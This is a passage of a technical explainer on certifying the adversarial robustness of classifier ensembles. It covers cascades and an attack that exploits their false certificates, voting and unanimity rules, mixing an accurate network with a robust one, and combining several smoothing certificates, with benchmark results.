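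The "cat" and "dog" members behave like this if the "dog" member comes first and ε is 0.6. At 0, the "dog" member's radius of 0.5 is too small, so the cascade moves on and certifies "cat" at radius 0.6. From 0.1 onwards, the "dog" member's radius is at least 0.6, so the cascade predicts "dog".

Mangal and colleagues built an attack around this weakness. It looks for a small change that makes a member with a different prediction certify it, while every earlier member fails to certify anything. They tried it on cascades that Wong and colleagues had published in 2018, with two to seven members each. These are the results for the larger of the two main architectures, in percent:

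| Dataset and radius | Best member's certified accuracy | Cascade's claimed certified accuracy | Cascade's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 13.3 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 9.7 |
| MNIST, Euclidean 1.58 | 44.0 | 74.5 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 52.7 | 64.9 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 17.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 36/255 | 50.3 | 58.7 | 57.2 |

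The attack exploited false certificates far more often on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. In the first row, it succeeded on 86% of the images that the cascade had classified correctly and certified, compared with 3% to 18% of such images on CIFAR-10.

Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below its best member's certified accuracy, but this holds in only 7 of their 15 cases, all 7 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 cascades may still be no more robust than their best members. A member's certified accuracy is a proven minimum, but a cascade's accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on its robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed more often.

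### Voting with certificates

Mangal and colleagues also give a sound voting rule. Each member votes for its predicted class, and the winner gets a certificate at radius ε only if its certified votes outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. Members without a certificate might all switch to that rival, so the rule counts them as if they had.

For any image, the radius this rule certifies never exceeds the largest radius that any member can certify. When three equally weighted members agree, the certified radius is the median of their radii. Certified accuracy can still rise if the members certify different images. For example, if three members each certify 50 of 100 images, and exactly two members certify each of 75 images, the vote certifies all 75.

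In the measurements, voting never beat the best member. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds certified too many of the same images. For one CIFAR-10 architecture, voting with equal weights certified 43.5% of images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, while the best member certified 46.4%. The cascades' members certified too few of the same images, because Wong and colleagues had trained each later member only on images that the earlier ones couldn't certify. When Mangal and colleagues learned the voting weights for these members, one member usually got more than 99% of the weight.

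### Requiring unanimity

Jonas and Evans tested a rule that accepts a prediction only when every member makes it, and otherwise rejects the input. Its certificate guarantees that no change within ε makes all members predict the same wrong class. One member certified at ε for the correct class is enough, because it still predicts that class under any such change. Reporting the largest certified radius among the correct members is therefore valid for this rule.

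The certificate is valid because its guarantee is weaker: an attacker may still be able to make the system reject the input. A system that rejected every input would therefore have a perfect certificate. Requiring unanimity suits cases where a person can handle the rejected inputs, but the resulting certified accuracy isn't comparable with that of a classifier that always outputs a class.

Certifying the average also certifies unanimity, but the converse doesn't hold. If the average scores the true class above every other class everywhere within ε, then for any wrong class, at least one member must score the true class higher, so the members can't all choose that wrong class.

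Jonas and Evans trained ten MNIST networks, each to resist changes to images of one digit. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, they compared them with a single network of the same architecture trained to resist changes to every digit:

| System | Certified | Errors on unaltered images | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 72.7% | 5.0% | – |
| Ten networks, unanimity | 85.4% | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Ten networks, average | 85.6% | 1.5% | – |

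Averaging did slightly better than unanimity and rejected no inputs. The 13-point gain over the single network is large, but the ensemble is ten times bigger and the baseline is weak. The best single network in the cascades of Mangal and colleagues certified 95.6% of MNIST images at the same radius.

### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

*Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) averages a robust network, with weight α, and a more accurate network that has no useful certificate, with weight 1 − α. Theorem 3 would give this mixture almost no radius, because the accurate network's Lipschitz constant can be enormous.

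Normalised scores make a better certificate possible. However an attacker changes the input, the accurate network can't favour a wrong class by more than 1, so it can't reduce the mixture's lead below that of the robust network by more than its own weight allows. The mixture keeps the robust network's prediction as long as that network's gap stays at or above (1 − α)/α. If the robust network has gap r and uniform sensitivity L, the mixture's radius is

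(r − (1 − α)/α) / (2L).

With α = 0.8, mixing subtracts 0.25 from the robust network's gap, so a network with a gap of 0.9 keeps 72% of its certified radius. It keeps 26% with α = 0.6 and none with α = 0.5. If the mixture used the accurate network's raw scores, which are unbounded, no α below 1 could guarantee a radius.

The mixture always has a smaller certified radius than the robust network alone, so it can only help by improving accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues found that a robust ResNet-18 had an average gap of 0.77 when it was right under attack, but only 0.43 when it was wrong on unaltered images. The accurate network can therefore often correct the robust one's mistakes without overriding its correct answers under attack. Across three pairs of networks, the mixture halved the robust network's error rate on unaltered images and kept 80% of its accuracy under attack.

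The certified results are weaker. Bai and colleagues mixed a 97.25% accurate ConvNeXt-T network with a smoothed classifier, and compared the mixture with an equally accurate classifier smoothed with less noise. Under the Lipschitz certificate, the mixture certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones. Under the stronger Gaussian certificate, the classifier with less noise could certify more images. With two classes, α = 0.8 and pA = 0.99, mixing shrinks the Lipschitz radius by about a quarter but reduces the Gaussian radius from 2.33σ to 0.81σ, because the Gaussian radius grows steeply as scores approach 1 and mixing lowers the scores.

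When the accurate network corrects a mistake by the robust one, the corrected prediction gets no certificate, because the proof covers only the robust network's predictions.

### Taking the largest of several certificates for one classifier

Choosing the largest radius is valid when all the certificates describe the same classifier. If one method proves that the classifier's prediction is constant within 0.5 of an input and another proves that it is constant within 0.8, the radius is at least 0.8. Because there is only one classifier, a nearby input cannot select a different one.

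*It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2023) applied this to randomized smoothing. It combined the one-sided Gaussian certificate with one based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and one based on differential privacy, which limits how much a random output reveals about its input. All three use the same noisy copies, so the extra computation is trivial. They also use the same confidence bounds on the class probabilities, so taking the largest radius doesn't raise the chance of error. Certificates from separate samples would need a correction for the added chance of error.

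On ImageNet, the gain depended on the noise level:

| σ | Accuracy | Median radius, one-sided Gaussian | Median radius, largest of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 43% | 1.57 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 27% | 1.49 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.00 | 2.07 |

The large gains come at noise levels where the classifier is rarely right. Heavy noise more often pushes pA to one half or below, where the one-sided certificate gives no radius. Cohen and colleagues' two-sided certificate is already the largest that pA and pB allow, so including it would have made the others redundant.

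The same approach works for an ensemble, as long as you fix how it makes predictions before choosing among certificates. For an average of small Lipschitz networks, for example, you could compute the radius derived from the members and then run an exact verifier on the combined network. Any larger radius the verifier proves is valid for the average, even if it exceeds every member's radius.
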